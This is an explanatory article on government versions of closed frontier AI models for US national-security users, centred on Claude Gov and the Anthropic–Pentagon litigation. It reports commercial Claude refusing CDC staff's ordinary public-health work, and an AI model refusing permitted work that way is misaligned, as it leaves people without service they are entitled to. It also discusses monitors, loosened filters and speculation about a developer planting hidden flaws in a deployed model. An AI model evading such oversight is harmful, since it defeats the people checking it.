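# Government versions of closed frontier AI models for national-security customers

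## How a developer limits a closed model, and how the US government gets one

Developers of closed frontier AI models sell versions of them to US defence and intelligence agencies. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model is closed if its developer does not publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, so customers use it through a service or a controlled installation. Since 2024, the American companies Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok) have brought such products to the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025. A government variant is a version that a developer offers specifically to government users, whether or not its weights differ from the commercial model's.

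A government version may be a retrained model, or it may be the ordinary model with a different filter, under a different contract, or on more secure computers. Which of these it is affects what an analyst or officer can get the model to do, and whether the developer would find out.

Pentagon staff use several companies' models for unclassified work through GenAI.mil, which had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Much of that work is paperwork. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) cites an Army corps whose nine writers used the platform to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, which the Pentagon says normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Other uses are closer to operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement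 from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that national-security agencies rely on Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation.

### Where a limit can sit

Much of what the public knows about these limits comes from a lawsuit Anthropic filed against the government in March 2026, after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. This legal finding lets the government exclude a supplier from national-security systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed three layers of protection on the commercial Claude in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026): training, safeguards that watch for harmful activity in real time, and a usage policy. Instructions supplied at run time can also restrict a model.

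A developer first limits a model through training. It teaches the model to predict text, then trains it further to behave in a certain way, which includes declining some requests. This learned behavior is spread through the model's weights, so no one can delete it as a single setting. Changing it takes fine-tuning, which is further training that alters a finished model's weights. Only the developer, or someone working with its permission, can fine-tune a closed model. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a version of Claude that the company fine-tuned for classified networks, and asserts that the company's government models refuse less often than its civilian ones.

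A customer has to test the model to detect such a change, because it cannot read the change off the weights. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before they approve it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. An individual user sees only whether the model helps or declines. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with its contractors and the government to fit the model to the agency's mission.

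*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions to 21 models, drawn from the US military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulation. Outright refusals were few and varied by model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never declined, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and the small open model LLaMA 3 8B declined some questions about weapons control, apparently because of words such as "engage". The test probably understates how often a military user would be refused, because *ARMOR 2025* removed violent wording from the questions and a quiz about doctrine is a milder request than help with an actual strike. It also covered mostly older or smaller models and no government variant. The paper attributes the refusals to safety filters, but it scored only the answers, which cannot show whether a filter stepped in or the model itself had learned to decline.

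The system prompt is text that the operator of a service places before the user's input. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) describes it as natural-language instructions that give the model guidelines for responding to queries. Whoever operates the application can rewrite it without retraining the model, whether that is the developer in its own app or a contractor or agency that has built a tool on the model. Users normally do not see the text, but they may notice that the model's manner has changed or that it has started to avoid a subject. Telling a model in the system prompt that its users are intelligence analysts may make it more forthcoming, but this leaves its trained habits in place, and the model does not follow the prompt as reliably as ordinary software follows instructions.

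A safety filter, or safety classifier, is a separate program that checks prompts or answers and can flag or block them. The party that runs the filter can tighten it, loosen it or turn it off without changing the model's weights. A blocked answer can look to the user much like a refusal, but the user sees no sign of a filter that only flags. Claude has both kinds. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the safeguards on the commercial model can intervene in some cases, whereas the government model has a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt and cannot affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic has no access to the scores.

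The last layer is the usage policy, the developer's contractual list of forbidden uses. It binds the customer but does not alter the model, which will respond as usual to a forbidden request unless another layer stops it. The court called the policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means. A developer can revise its general policy on its own, but changing terms negotiated with a customer requires both parties' agreement. The developer can also grant a policy exception, a written permission for a named customer to do something the general policy forbids. The public knows only the terms that one of the parties publishes or a court discloses. Since 2025 the Pentagon has sought to replace lists of forbidden uses with a clause allowing any lawful use.

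A change at one layer does not carry over to the next. A developer's contract may permit the analysis of foreign intelligence while its model still refuses to analyze the documents, or the contract may forbid a use that the model would perform. Anthropic says it changed both the contract terms and the model for government customers, with an addendum that permits the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence and a model that is less likely to refuse such work.

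Federal disclosure rules only partly help in finding out what a vendor has changed. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, instructs agencies on how to buy language models free of ideological bias. Agencies must ask vendors for their usage policies and for documentation of the model. Depending on the planned use, they may also ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, training after the first stage, and modifications by third parties. But national-security systems are exempt, as Lawfare noted in its summary, and are only encouraged to comply. Even where the memo applies in full, the information goes to the agency, not the public.

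### Two delivery routes

A developer can run its model as a cloud service on computers it controls. Because every prompt and answer passes through those computers, the developer can filter the traffic, keep records, rewrite the system prompt or substitute a newer model.

OpenAI says it kept this kind of control in its agreement for classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates the safety classifiers, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. The company argues that this lets it independently verify that the Pentagon respects the agreement's limits, but it does not specify how much of the classified traffic its staff can read. It also says that other developers have reduced their safeguards and rely mainly on usage policies. OpenAI competes with those developers and made this claim the day after it won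 the agreement. The court's findings on Claude's government filter give the claim some support, but Anthropic's models still have the limits built into them during training.

The other route is through a cloud or software contractor, which installs a copy of the model on a classified network. These government networks are used for secret or top-secret work and have no link to the public internet. When Anthropic announced its July 2025 Pentagon award, it named two such partners, Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, had built Claude into its tools on classified networks, and the government models ran on Amazon's infrastructure.

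A prompt typed on such a network cannot reach the developer. The contractor or the agency holds any logs. According to the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. After that, it cannot view prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself; Anthropic has to train a replacement, which is tested before anyone uses it. A March 2026 Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The court found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do this, and the government later backed away from the claim.

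A developer sets its limits on an installed model before delivery, through training and the contract. After that, it depends on the customer to follow the terms and on the contractor to report what happens. Running the model as a service gives the developer more control but requires a continuing role inside the customer's operations, which a military customer has obvious reasons to dislike.

### Security levels

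US agencies classify information by how much damage its disclosure could do to national security. Disclosing secret information could cause serious damage, and disclosing top-secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. Some unclassified information, called "controlled unclassified information", is still sensitive enough that law or policy requires safeguards for it.

FedRAMP is the government-wide programme that assesses, authorises and monitors the security of commercial cloud services for federal agencies. The Pentagon adds its own scale of Impact Levels, which DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a guide from the Pentagon's information-systems agency, sets out:

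- Impact Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information.
- Impact Level 5 covers controlled information that needs stronger protection, together with unclassified national-security systems.
- Impact Level 6 covers classified information up to secret. For anything higher, the guide refers customers to cloud services that the intelligence community offers.

These ratings all concern data protection, so a service can have every one of them and still run a model that behaves just like the commercial version. Even at Impact Level 6, where a provider must dedicate separate infrastructure to the government, DISA expects that infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial offering.

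GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its general workforce, opened on 9 December 2025. The War Department (2025) said that every tool on it was certified for controlled unclassified information and Impact Level 5. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, relayed a press report that companies already operate on the platform at "Impact Levels 6 and 7", although DISA's scale has no Level 7. The report is also hard to reconcile with Military Times, which two months later described GenAI.mil as a Level 5 platform for unclassified work, separate from the AI that the Pentagon is developing for combat.

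### The offerings, 2024 to 2026

- **November 2024.** Intelligence and defence agencies begin using Claude through Palantir, according to an earlier ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit, the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.
- **March 2025.** The Pentagon begins using Claude Gov, Anthropic's dedicated models for national-security users, through contractors' platforms.
- **16 June 2025.** OpenAI (2025) launches OpenAI for Government.
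- **14 July 2025.** xAI (2025) launches xAI for Government, which offers the Grok models.
- **9 December 2025.** Gemini for Government becomes the first model service on GenAI.mil.
- **27 February 2026.** OpenAI reaches its agreement with the Pentagon for classified environments.
- **31 August 2026.** ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government join Gemini on GenAI.mil.

The Pentagon first contracted with all four companies in the summer of 2025. On 14 July, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon may spend much less. OpenAI had announced a contract with the same office and the same maximum value a month earlier, so the July list probably includes that award rather than a second one.

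The money was for development work. CDAO wanted "agentic AI workflows" for warfighting, intelligence and office systems. In these workflows, a model uses tools to carry out a series of steps instead of answering one question. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build working prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data. OpenAI mentioned health care for service members, acquisition data and cyber defence, and said every use must follow its usage policies. CDAO's announcement did not specify which model versions the Pentagon would receive or what it would be barred from doing with them.

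Product names do little to fill that gap. "Government edition" may mean secure hosting, a changed contract or a retrained model, and one brand can cover more than one of these. OpenAI used one name for both ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Gov, which offer its models in secure environments, and "custom models for national security", which are available on a limited basis. xAI likewise grouped its commercial Grok products with promised custom models for particular customers. In its announcement, Anthropic distinguished the Claude Gov models it had built for national-security customers from an accredited version of Claude for Enterprise, its ordinary business product.

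Official descriptions can add to the confusion. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article from the Pentagon's news service, Lopez called the Gemini on GenAI.mil the department's "special version". Google Cloud (2025) defined Gemini for Government as a platform that combines its authorised commercial cloud with its AI models and agent tools for unclassified work. By that definition, the department's version may be special only in how it is hosted.

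## Anthropic's usage-policy exceptions for government users

Anthropic changed its contracts for government users before it retrained a model for them. It announced the first exceptions to its usage policy in June 2024, about nine months before the Pentagon began using the retrained model, Claude Gov.

The general policy rules out much of what armed forces and intelligence agencies do. In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic said the policy prohibits, among other things, exploiting cyber vulnerabilities, designing weapons or ways to deliver them, and putting people under surveillance without their consent. Anthropic also told the court that civilian users may not use Claude to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence.

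In a parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic says in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. An agency that wanted Claude for intelligence work therefore needed a policy with different terms.

### The 2024 exceptions

Anthropic announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies" in a short post, *Expanding access to Claude for government*. It did not name the agencies. The exceptions allowed only legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to act.

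All other restrictions in the general policy stayed in force, including those Anthropic named on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. An analyst at an approved agency could ask Claude to search reports for signs that a foreign army was preparing to move, but could not ask it for help in attacking that army. The exception covered analysis, such as sorting intercepted messages, but nothing in the announcement extended it to collection, such as intercepting them.

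Anthropic's examples, which few readers would object to, illustrate the permission but do not define it. The announced test was whether the analysis was legally authorised, so it would also seem to allow a profile of a foreign official or a study of a rival's weapons programme. Anthropic summarised the exceptions in the post but did not publish their text, so their exact limits are unknown.

Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to the dangers of a model's capabilities. The exceptions as announced would not cover a later model that Anthropic placed at a higher level, even for an agency that already had them.

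In the same post, Anthropic announced that two commercial models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, were available in Amazon's software marketplace for the US intelligence community and in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government customers. Anthropic wrote that it was adapting its "service agreements" to governments' needs and legal authorities, but did not mention retraining. Many of the uses it suggested, such as reviewing documents and writing training scenarios, would probably not have needed an exception.

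### Delivery through Palantir and Amazon

A few months later, on 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models for classified work inside Palantir's AI Platform, running on Amazon Web Services. The models had become available there earlier that month.

The agencies accessed the models through SageMaker, Amazon's managed service for running machine-learning models. They did so in a Palantir environment accredited at Impact Level 6, which allows information classified up to secret. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) described the environment as one of Palantir's most strictly vetted systems and Amazon as a key investor in Anthropic.

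The companies said agencies would use Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and inform officials' decisions in time-sensitive situations. They described hosting and access in some detail but did not mention a changed model or any usage terms. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents built on Palantir's platform and Claude to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. He said Palantir was now providing the same advantage to the government.

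That suggests the agencies got the ordinary Claude on more secure computers. The evidence is not conclusive, because companies often leave technical changes out of press releases, and Palantir could have written its own system prompt without announcing it. If the model was the ordinary one, an approved agency could have had permission between November 2024 and March 2025 to analyse foreign intelligence with a model that Anthropic had not retrained for that work. Anthropic acknowledges in its appeal brief that standard commercial versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, but how often that happened on Palantir's platform is unknown.

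Delivery through a contractor also affected who agreed to the terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to the usage policy for Pentagon work. A Pentagon memorandum from March 2026 likewise refers to the terms of service in Anthropic's contract with a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the government. Anthropic dates its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office to 2025, and before then the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude came through another company's contract.

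### How the terms widened

By the time of the lawsuit, the exceptions had become the government addendum that Anthropic describes in its complaint. The only example Anthropic gives there is foreign intelligence analysis, which is essentially the exception from June 2024. But a few paragraphs earlier, it lists software engineering for offensive cyber operations among Claude's defence applications, which suggests that the permitted uses may have expanded.

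In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, as of January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work permitted activities including foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection". The court also found that the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

| Use | General policy | Exceptions announced in June 2024 | Pentagon terms as of January 2026 |
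|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Forbidden | Allowed for selected agencies | Allowed |
| Collecting intelligence | Surveillance without consent forbidden | No exception announced | Some collection allowed |
| Offensive cyber operations | Exploiting vulnerabilities forbidden | Malicious cyber operations forbidden | Allowed |
| Designing weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not among the permissions the court listed |
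| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The permission for offensive cyber operations, which involve breaking into or damaging other people's computer systems, is the clearest departure from the 2024 announcement. Anthropic could argue that the Pentagon terms are consistent with that announcement because a lawful military operation is not "malicious". That argument would not reconcile the terms with Anthropic's general policy, which the company says forbids exploiting cyber vulnerabilities. The wording on collection is harder to assess because the court did not explain which kinds of collection Anthropic allowed.

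Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which took effect on 15 September 2025, set out more detailed rules on hacking for users without a government exception. It also addressed the growing ability of Anthropic's models to act on their own. The company cited the risk that people would use these capabilities to create malware and carry out cyberattacks. By January 2026, the Pentagon had terms that allowed it to use Claude for its own cyberattacks.

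It is unclear when Anthropic agreed to this, since the court established what the terms were in January 2026 but not when they changed. Anthropic may have widened them when the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov in March 2025, or only after the Pentagon began pressing it that autumn to accept all lawful uses. The change would look like a concession if it came after that pressure began, but like ordinary tailoring for a customer if it came in March. The court's account relies on a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He had an interest in making the company look accommodating, but the government did not dispute what he said about the terms.

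Anthropic's public help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), was out of date. The version dated 16 March, a week after the company sued, still gives foreign intelligence analysis as its only example of a permitted exception. It states that all other restrictions remain, including those on weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations, and it keeps the limit to AI Safety Level 2. Someone relying on this page would not expect any government contract to include offensive cyber operations.

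The page opens with a broader rule that lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities if it judges that the contract and safeguards sufficiently reduce the potential harm. Most likely, the page describes what Anthropic offers governments in general, while the Pentagon's contractors had negotiated broader terms. Anthropic does not explain the difference on the page, or how the safety-level limit applies to the Pentagon's models.

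To decide which government bodies qualify, Anthropic says it considers:

- whether the model suits the proposed use;
- the agency's legal authorities;
- its willingness to stay in dialogue with Anthropic;
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes;
- how far independent and democratic institutions oversee the agency and its use of AI.

Anthropic does not say how it weighs these criteria, so it could turn down an agency that meets most of them. The fourth and fifth also depend on facts that can change after signing, for example if a new law passes or an inspector is weakened.

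Agencies without an exception remained under Anthropic's general rules, which were comparatively strict on surveillance. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* relayed a report that Anthropic's policy had fewer carve-outs than its competitors'. OpenAI, for instance, restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow monitoring that the law authorises.

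### The refusals at the CDC

A usage-policy exception is not always enough to stop a model from refusing requests. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) met refusals while using the commercial Claude. Even if Anthropic had signed an exception covering every question they wanted to ask, the refusals would have continued until someone changed the model's weights, the filters or the system prompt.

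The incident is an imperfect test of this because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not describe the CDC's contract or say what the staff had asked. The usage policy might have forbidden some of the same requests. Public-health agencies study dangerous pathogens, so the staff's requests may have conflicted with developers' efforts to stop their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but this is a guess. A filter, rather than the model, may also have blocked some of the prompts.

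The government later cited the incident in court as one of its reasons for no longer trusting Anthropic. The judge was not persuaded, because she found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with how the company resolved the problem. In the wider dispute, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington has since ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude from its supply chain on national-security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. That case concerns a separate designation under a different statute, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

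Neither side's account in the district court's order explains how Anthropic fixed the problem. Ramasamy declared only that the company "worked promptly" with its partners and the government to make the model suit the CDC's work. Anthropic may have moved the agency to Claude Gov, but it is just as possible that someone loosened a filter for the CDC's account or wrote a system prompt telling the model that its users were public-health professionals.

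When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, announced that it would disable "enterprise Claude". If that means Anthropic's ordinary business product, the department was still using it after the incident. This is weak evidence about the CDC, because the notice covered the whole department and the CDC may have had its own arrangement.

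The repair also seems to have taken a while. Anthropic wrote in an email to the Pentagon during their contract negotiations that the CDC issue was "now almost resolved". Those emails began on 4 December 2025, so some of the problem remained at least until then. The court did not say in which month of 2025 the refusals started, so Ramasamy's "promptly" cannot be checked. Another agency with the same problem could not tell from the order whether to ask Anthropic for a different model, a different filter setting or a few new lines in the system prompt.

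## Claude Gov, a fine-tuned model for classified networks

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models it had retrained for US national-security customers only. The company wrote that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using the models, and that only people working in classified environments could access them. These agencies had the retrained models in the same year that CDC staff were getting refusals from the commercial Claude.

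Anthropic claimed four improvements:

- The models "refuse less when engaging with classified information".
- They understand intelligence and defence documents better.
- They are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security.
- They interpret complex cybersecurity data better, for use in intelligence analysis.

The first of these concerns what the model is willing to do, while the other three are skills that any customer might want and that raise few questions about safeguards. Anthropic suggested using the models for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. It said it had built them using direct feedback from government customers and had put them through the same safety testing as every other Claude model.

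Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cited an unnamed person familiar with the product, who said the models could run in top-secret environments. The Palantir environment of November 2024 handled information only up to secret, one level lower. Another news report, *Anthropic launches new Claude service for military and intelligence use*, noted that Anthropic did not confirm how long agencies had been using the models. The Pentagon's start date, March 2025, became public only in the lawsuit.

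Amodei later claimed that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to provide custom models for national-security customers. The public announcements are consistent with this, since OpenAI announced its own less than two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Gov. But Anthropic had supplied Claude Gov for about three months before announcing it, and a rival could have supplied a similar model even earlier without announcing it.

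### What the retraining changed

In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic referred to a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". If that description is accurate, the government model's weights differ from those of the commercial one. The wording is more specific than "custom models", which could have meant the ordinary Claude with a special system prompt. The name Claude Gov appears five paragraphs later, not in that sentence, but the complaint describes no other model that fits.

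A developer fine-tunes a model by collecting examples of the behaviour it wants and adjusting the model's weights to make that behaviour more likely. To reduce refusals over classified documents, the examples would presumably include pages marked secret, paired with answers that carry out the task. Anthropic could use fictional documents for this instead of real secrets. The company has not disclosed its method.

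It makes sense for the commercial model to refuse to work with a page marked "top secret", because a member of the public who pastes one in may well have got it from a leak. On a classified network, almost every document worth analysing has such a marking, so the same caution would make the model nearly useless. In its appeal brief, Anthropic attributes the commercial model's refusals to its ordinary guardrails and says that Claude Gov has different ones. To that extent, the retraining corrects the model's assumptions about who is using it, and an agency could ask for that correction without wanting help with anything dangerous.

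In the complaint, Anthropic describes a broader change. It says the model also declines less often when asked for things civilian customers would not be allowed to request, such as help with handling classified documents, military operations and threat analysis. "Military operations" could mean anything from planning fuel deliveries to choosing targets, and Anthropic does not say which of these tasks the model is now more willing to do.

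The same sentence also conflates what the commercial model refuses with what the commercial policy forbids. Corporate security staff routinely analyze threats, and the forbidden uses that Anthropic lists elsewhere in the complaint include neither threat analysis nor the handling of classified documents. The retraining probably removed some refusals that were overcautious and some that reflected real prohibitions. Anthropic's filings do not establish how much of each it removed, which is the main thing an outsider would want to know about Claude Gov.

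By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, but the June 2025 announcement mentions only the interpretation of cybersecurity data, so it is hard to tell whether this use required special training. Anthropic may have trained Claude Gov to help with attacks without advertising it. Or the ordinary Claude may already do most of the programming involved, since much of the code for an attack looks like any other code, and the contract may have been the only obstacle.

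According to the complaint, Anthropic did not develop Claude or Claude Gov for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, and it has not trained or tested Claude for that use. This is a statement about reliability and does not mean that Claude Gov would refuse. A model with no special training for a task will usually attempt it anyway, perhaps badly, and a weapons system could break the work into small steps, such as sorting sensor reports or ranking a list, that do not look like warfare.

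Claude Gov is also separate from the prototypes that Anthropic was to fine-tune on the Pentagon's own data under a July 2025 award. The Pentagon had already been using Claude Gov for about four months when it made the award. Anthropic writes in the complaint that it agreed to define possible uses and "eventually" design a prototype service, but it describes only the work of defining uses. The Pentagon has since cancelled the award, according to the appeal brief. Nothing in either filing suggests that a Claude model trained on Pentagon data ever went into service.

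### The monitor

Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. A risk score is normally an estimate of how likely a prompt is to be part of something harmful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not explain what the monitor counts as harmful, how high a score must be to matter, or who reads the results. The agency or the contractor that runs the platform most likely reads them, since there would be little point in recording scores that nobody could see.

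In its appeal brief, Anthropic added that it cannot operate or access "any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" once a partner has deployed the model. A probe is a small detector that reads a model's internal activity instead of the text the model is processing. Anthropic's wording does not rule out the Pentagon or a contractor running such systems itself.

An intelligence agency has good reasons to want a monitor that cannot intervene. Its analysts routinely study bombs, smuggling routes and hacking tools, and a filter built to catch civilian misuse would flag much of that work. A wrongly blocked answer could also delay them in an emergency. The drawback is that Anthropic has nothing in place to stop the answer when Claude Gov goes along with a bad request, and it has also trained the model to decline less.

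Under this arrangement, Anthropic also has to wait for a customer to tell it about new ways to misuse Claude Gov. With the commercial Claude, it can learn of them from flagged traffic and adjust its filters or the next model. If an office used Claude Gov for something its contract forbids, only that office's own agency or its contractor would have a record of the high score.

### Installation and replacement

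The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called an installed Claude model "static". The Pentagon had argued the opposite. In a March 2026 memorandum, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed model of this kind does not learn from its users. A document that an analyst pastes into a conversation affects the answers in that conversation but does not change the model's weights. New training data can reach the Pentagon only in a new model, which has to go through the tests again.

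"Static" describes only the weights, though. The contractor may rewrite the system prompt, connect the model to another database or give it new tools, and any of these changes could make Claude Gov more useful or more erratic for analysts without Anthropic's involvement.

Replacing the whole model is a clumsy way to correct a fault. Engineers can fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but retraining a language model to fix one behavior may change others, so testers cannot assume the new version will still do everything the old one did well. Until the replacement passes testing, users have to put up with the fault or work around it. The advantage is that the model stays the same until the customer decides to change it, which few users of commercial AI services can count on.

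There is no public information on how often the Pentagon has replaced Claude Gov with a newer version. In the complaint, Anthropic names Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its newest commercial models as of February 2026 but gives no version number for Claude Gov. Officers on a classified network may have had a model close to those two or one a year older.

### Testing before release

Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the Pentagon's evaluations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company's role is limited to responding to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. In its appeal brief, Anthropic says the government can directly test any aspect of the model's behaviour.

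The Pentagon's own testing has a clear advantage over a developer's, because the Pentagon knows what its staff will ask. It can also keep its test prompts secret, so Anthropic cannot train a model to do well on those particular prompts. An agency that worries about refusals can try the requests its analysts make every day and count how many the model refuses.

Rare behaviour is harder to catch. In the complaint, Anthropic explains that a model draws its answers from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A tester who tries a prompt ten times may miss behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand tries, but if a platform has many users, one of them will eventually encounter it. Testing is even less likely to catch a fault that appears only after an unusual phrase that no tester thinks to type.

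That would have been the Pentagon's best argument for distrusting a model it had tested itself, but the Pentagon did not develop it. The court noted that the government's record does not discuss the tests or explain why they would fail to reveal drift or hidden biases. The argument would also have applied to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

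Anthropic's other approvals were not tests of the model, though they are sometimes mistaken for them. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, authorised Claude for FedRAMP High work and for Impact Levels 4 and 5. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency also gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which allows the company to support classified projects. Neither approval shows how often Claude Gov refuses requests or what it will help with.

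Anthropic also says in the complaint that in 2024 it became the first frontier developer to work with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a top-secret environment. The model was probably an ordinary Claude model, because the evaluation took place before the Pentagon began using Claude Gov. Anthropic does not name the model or give the result in the complaint.

### How firm the evidence is

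The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed nearly all of these facts under the heading "undisputed". It was ruling by summary judgment, which lets a court decide a case without a trial when the parties have no real dispute about the facts that matter. "Undisputed" here means that the other side produced no contrary evidence, and the judge did not inspect a classified network to confirm the facts.

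The court repeatedly cites Ramasamy's declaration on the monitor, the installation and the tests. He is well placed to know about them. According to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*, he joined Anthropic in 2025 after six years at Amazon Web Services, where he oversaw AI deployments for government clients, including classified ones. But he is also an executive of the company that was suing, and he joined it at about the time the Pentagon started using Claude Gov.

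The government's position in court is better evidence than the declaration alone, because the Pentagon controls the computers on which Claude Gov runs and had good reason to look for a back door. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that, at a hearing in March 2026, the government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model. The government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, although it said an audit was under way.

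The Pentagon was less accommodating in the parallel case in Washington. Michael submitted a further declaration there, listing ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. Anthropic describes the declaration in its appeal brief and replies that it has "no ability to access, alter, or shut" down a model inside a secure government system.

Anthropic trains the model and acknowledges that it can influence Claude's behaviour for the Pentagon until operational deployment. If it wanted to plant a hidden flaw, it would have to do so before then, and the Pentagon's tests would be the main defence. Anthropic responds to this suspicion mainly by disputing the motive, arguing that a company intent on sabotage would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's contract terms and kept its access.

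Michael's declaration refers to Anthropic engineers with security clearances when it discusses the period after delivery. Anthropic does not deny that such engineers could work on a deployed model, but says that only the Pentagon could let them in and that it would supervise their work. So "no access" means that Anthropic cannot get in uninvited, over a network or in person. The brief also limits the claim to "existing arrangements". Anthropic's access could be quite different if the Pentagon ever used Claude as a service on computers that Anthropic runs.

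The evidence that Anthropic retrained the model is weaker than the evidence that it was installed. In its appeals court brief, Anthropic says it trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better, and cites two pages of the appendix. The words it quotes from the first of those pages match its June 2025 announcement exactly. The evidence in the court papers on this point therefore seems to come from that announcement, apart from the complaint's phrase about fine-tuning. The claim is still very likely true, because Anthropic had little to gain from inventing it, and the Pentagon had been using the model for a year and would have noticed if it refused as often as the commercial version.

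### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic has described the purpose of Claude Gov without giving the details that would let an outsider judge it. Its announcement and the court papers leave out:

- how often Claude Gov refuses, on any set of prompts, and how often the commercial model refuses the same ones;
- what data Anthropic used for the fine-tuning, and whether any of it was classified;
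- which commercial model each version started from;
- what the monitor looks for;
- what the safety tests found.

Anthropic publishes system cards for its commercial models, reporting their test results and known weaknesses. It does not appear to have published one for Claude Gov, and it cites none in the announcement or the complaint.

Anthropic's announcement says Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but without the results, readers can't tell whether it performed as well. Developers commonly test safety by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it declines. A model trained to decline less should do worse on some of those requests, unless the training affected only how it handles documents with classification markings. The results would show which is true, and whether Anthropic accepted lower scores in some areas, such as hacking,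 but not in others, such as biological weapons.

In the complaint, Anthropic dropped the word "same" and said that Claude Gov models undergo rigorous safety testing "consistent with Anthropic's commitment to responsible AI". The change may only be a lawyer's paraphrase, but the wording would also be natural if the company had adapted some tests for government use.

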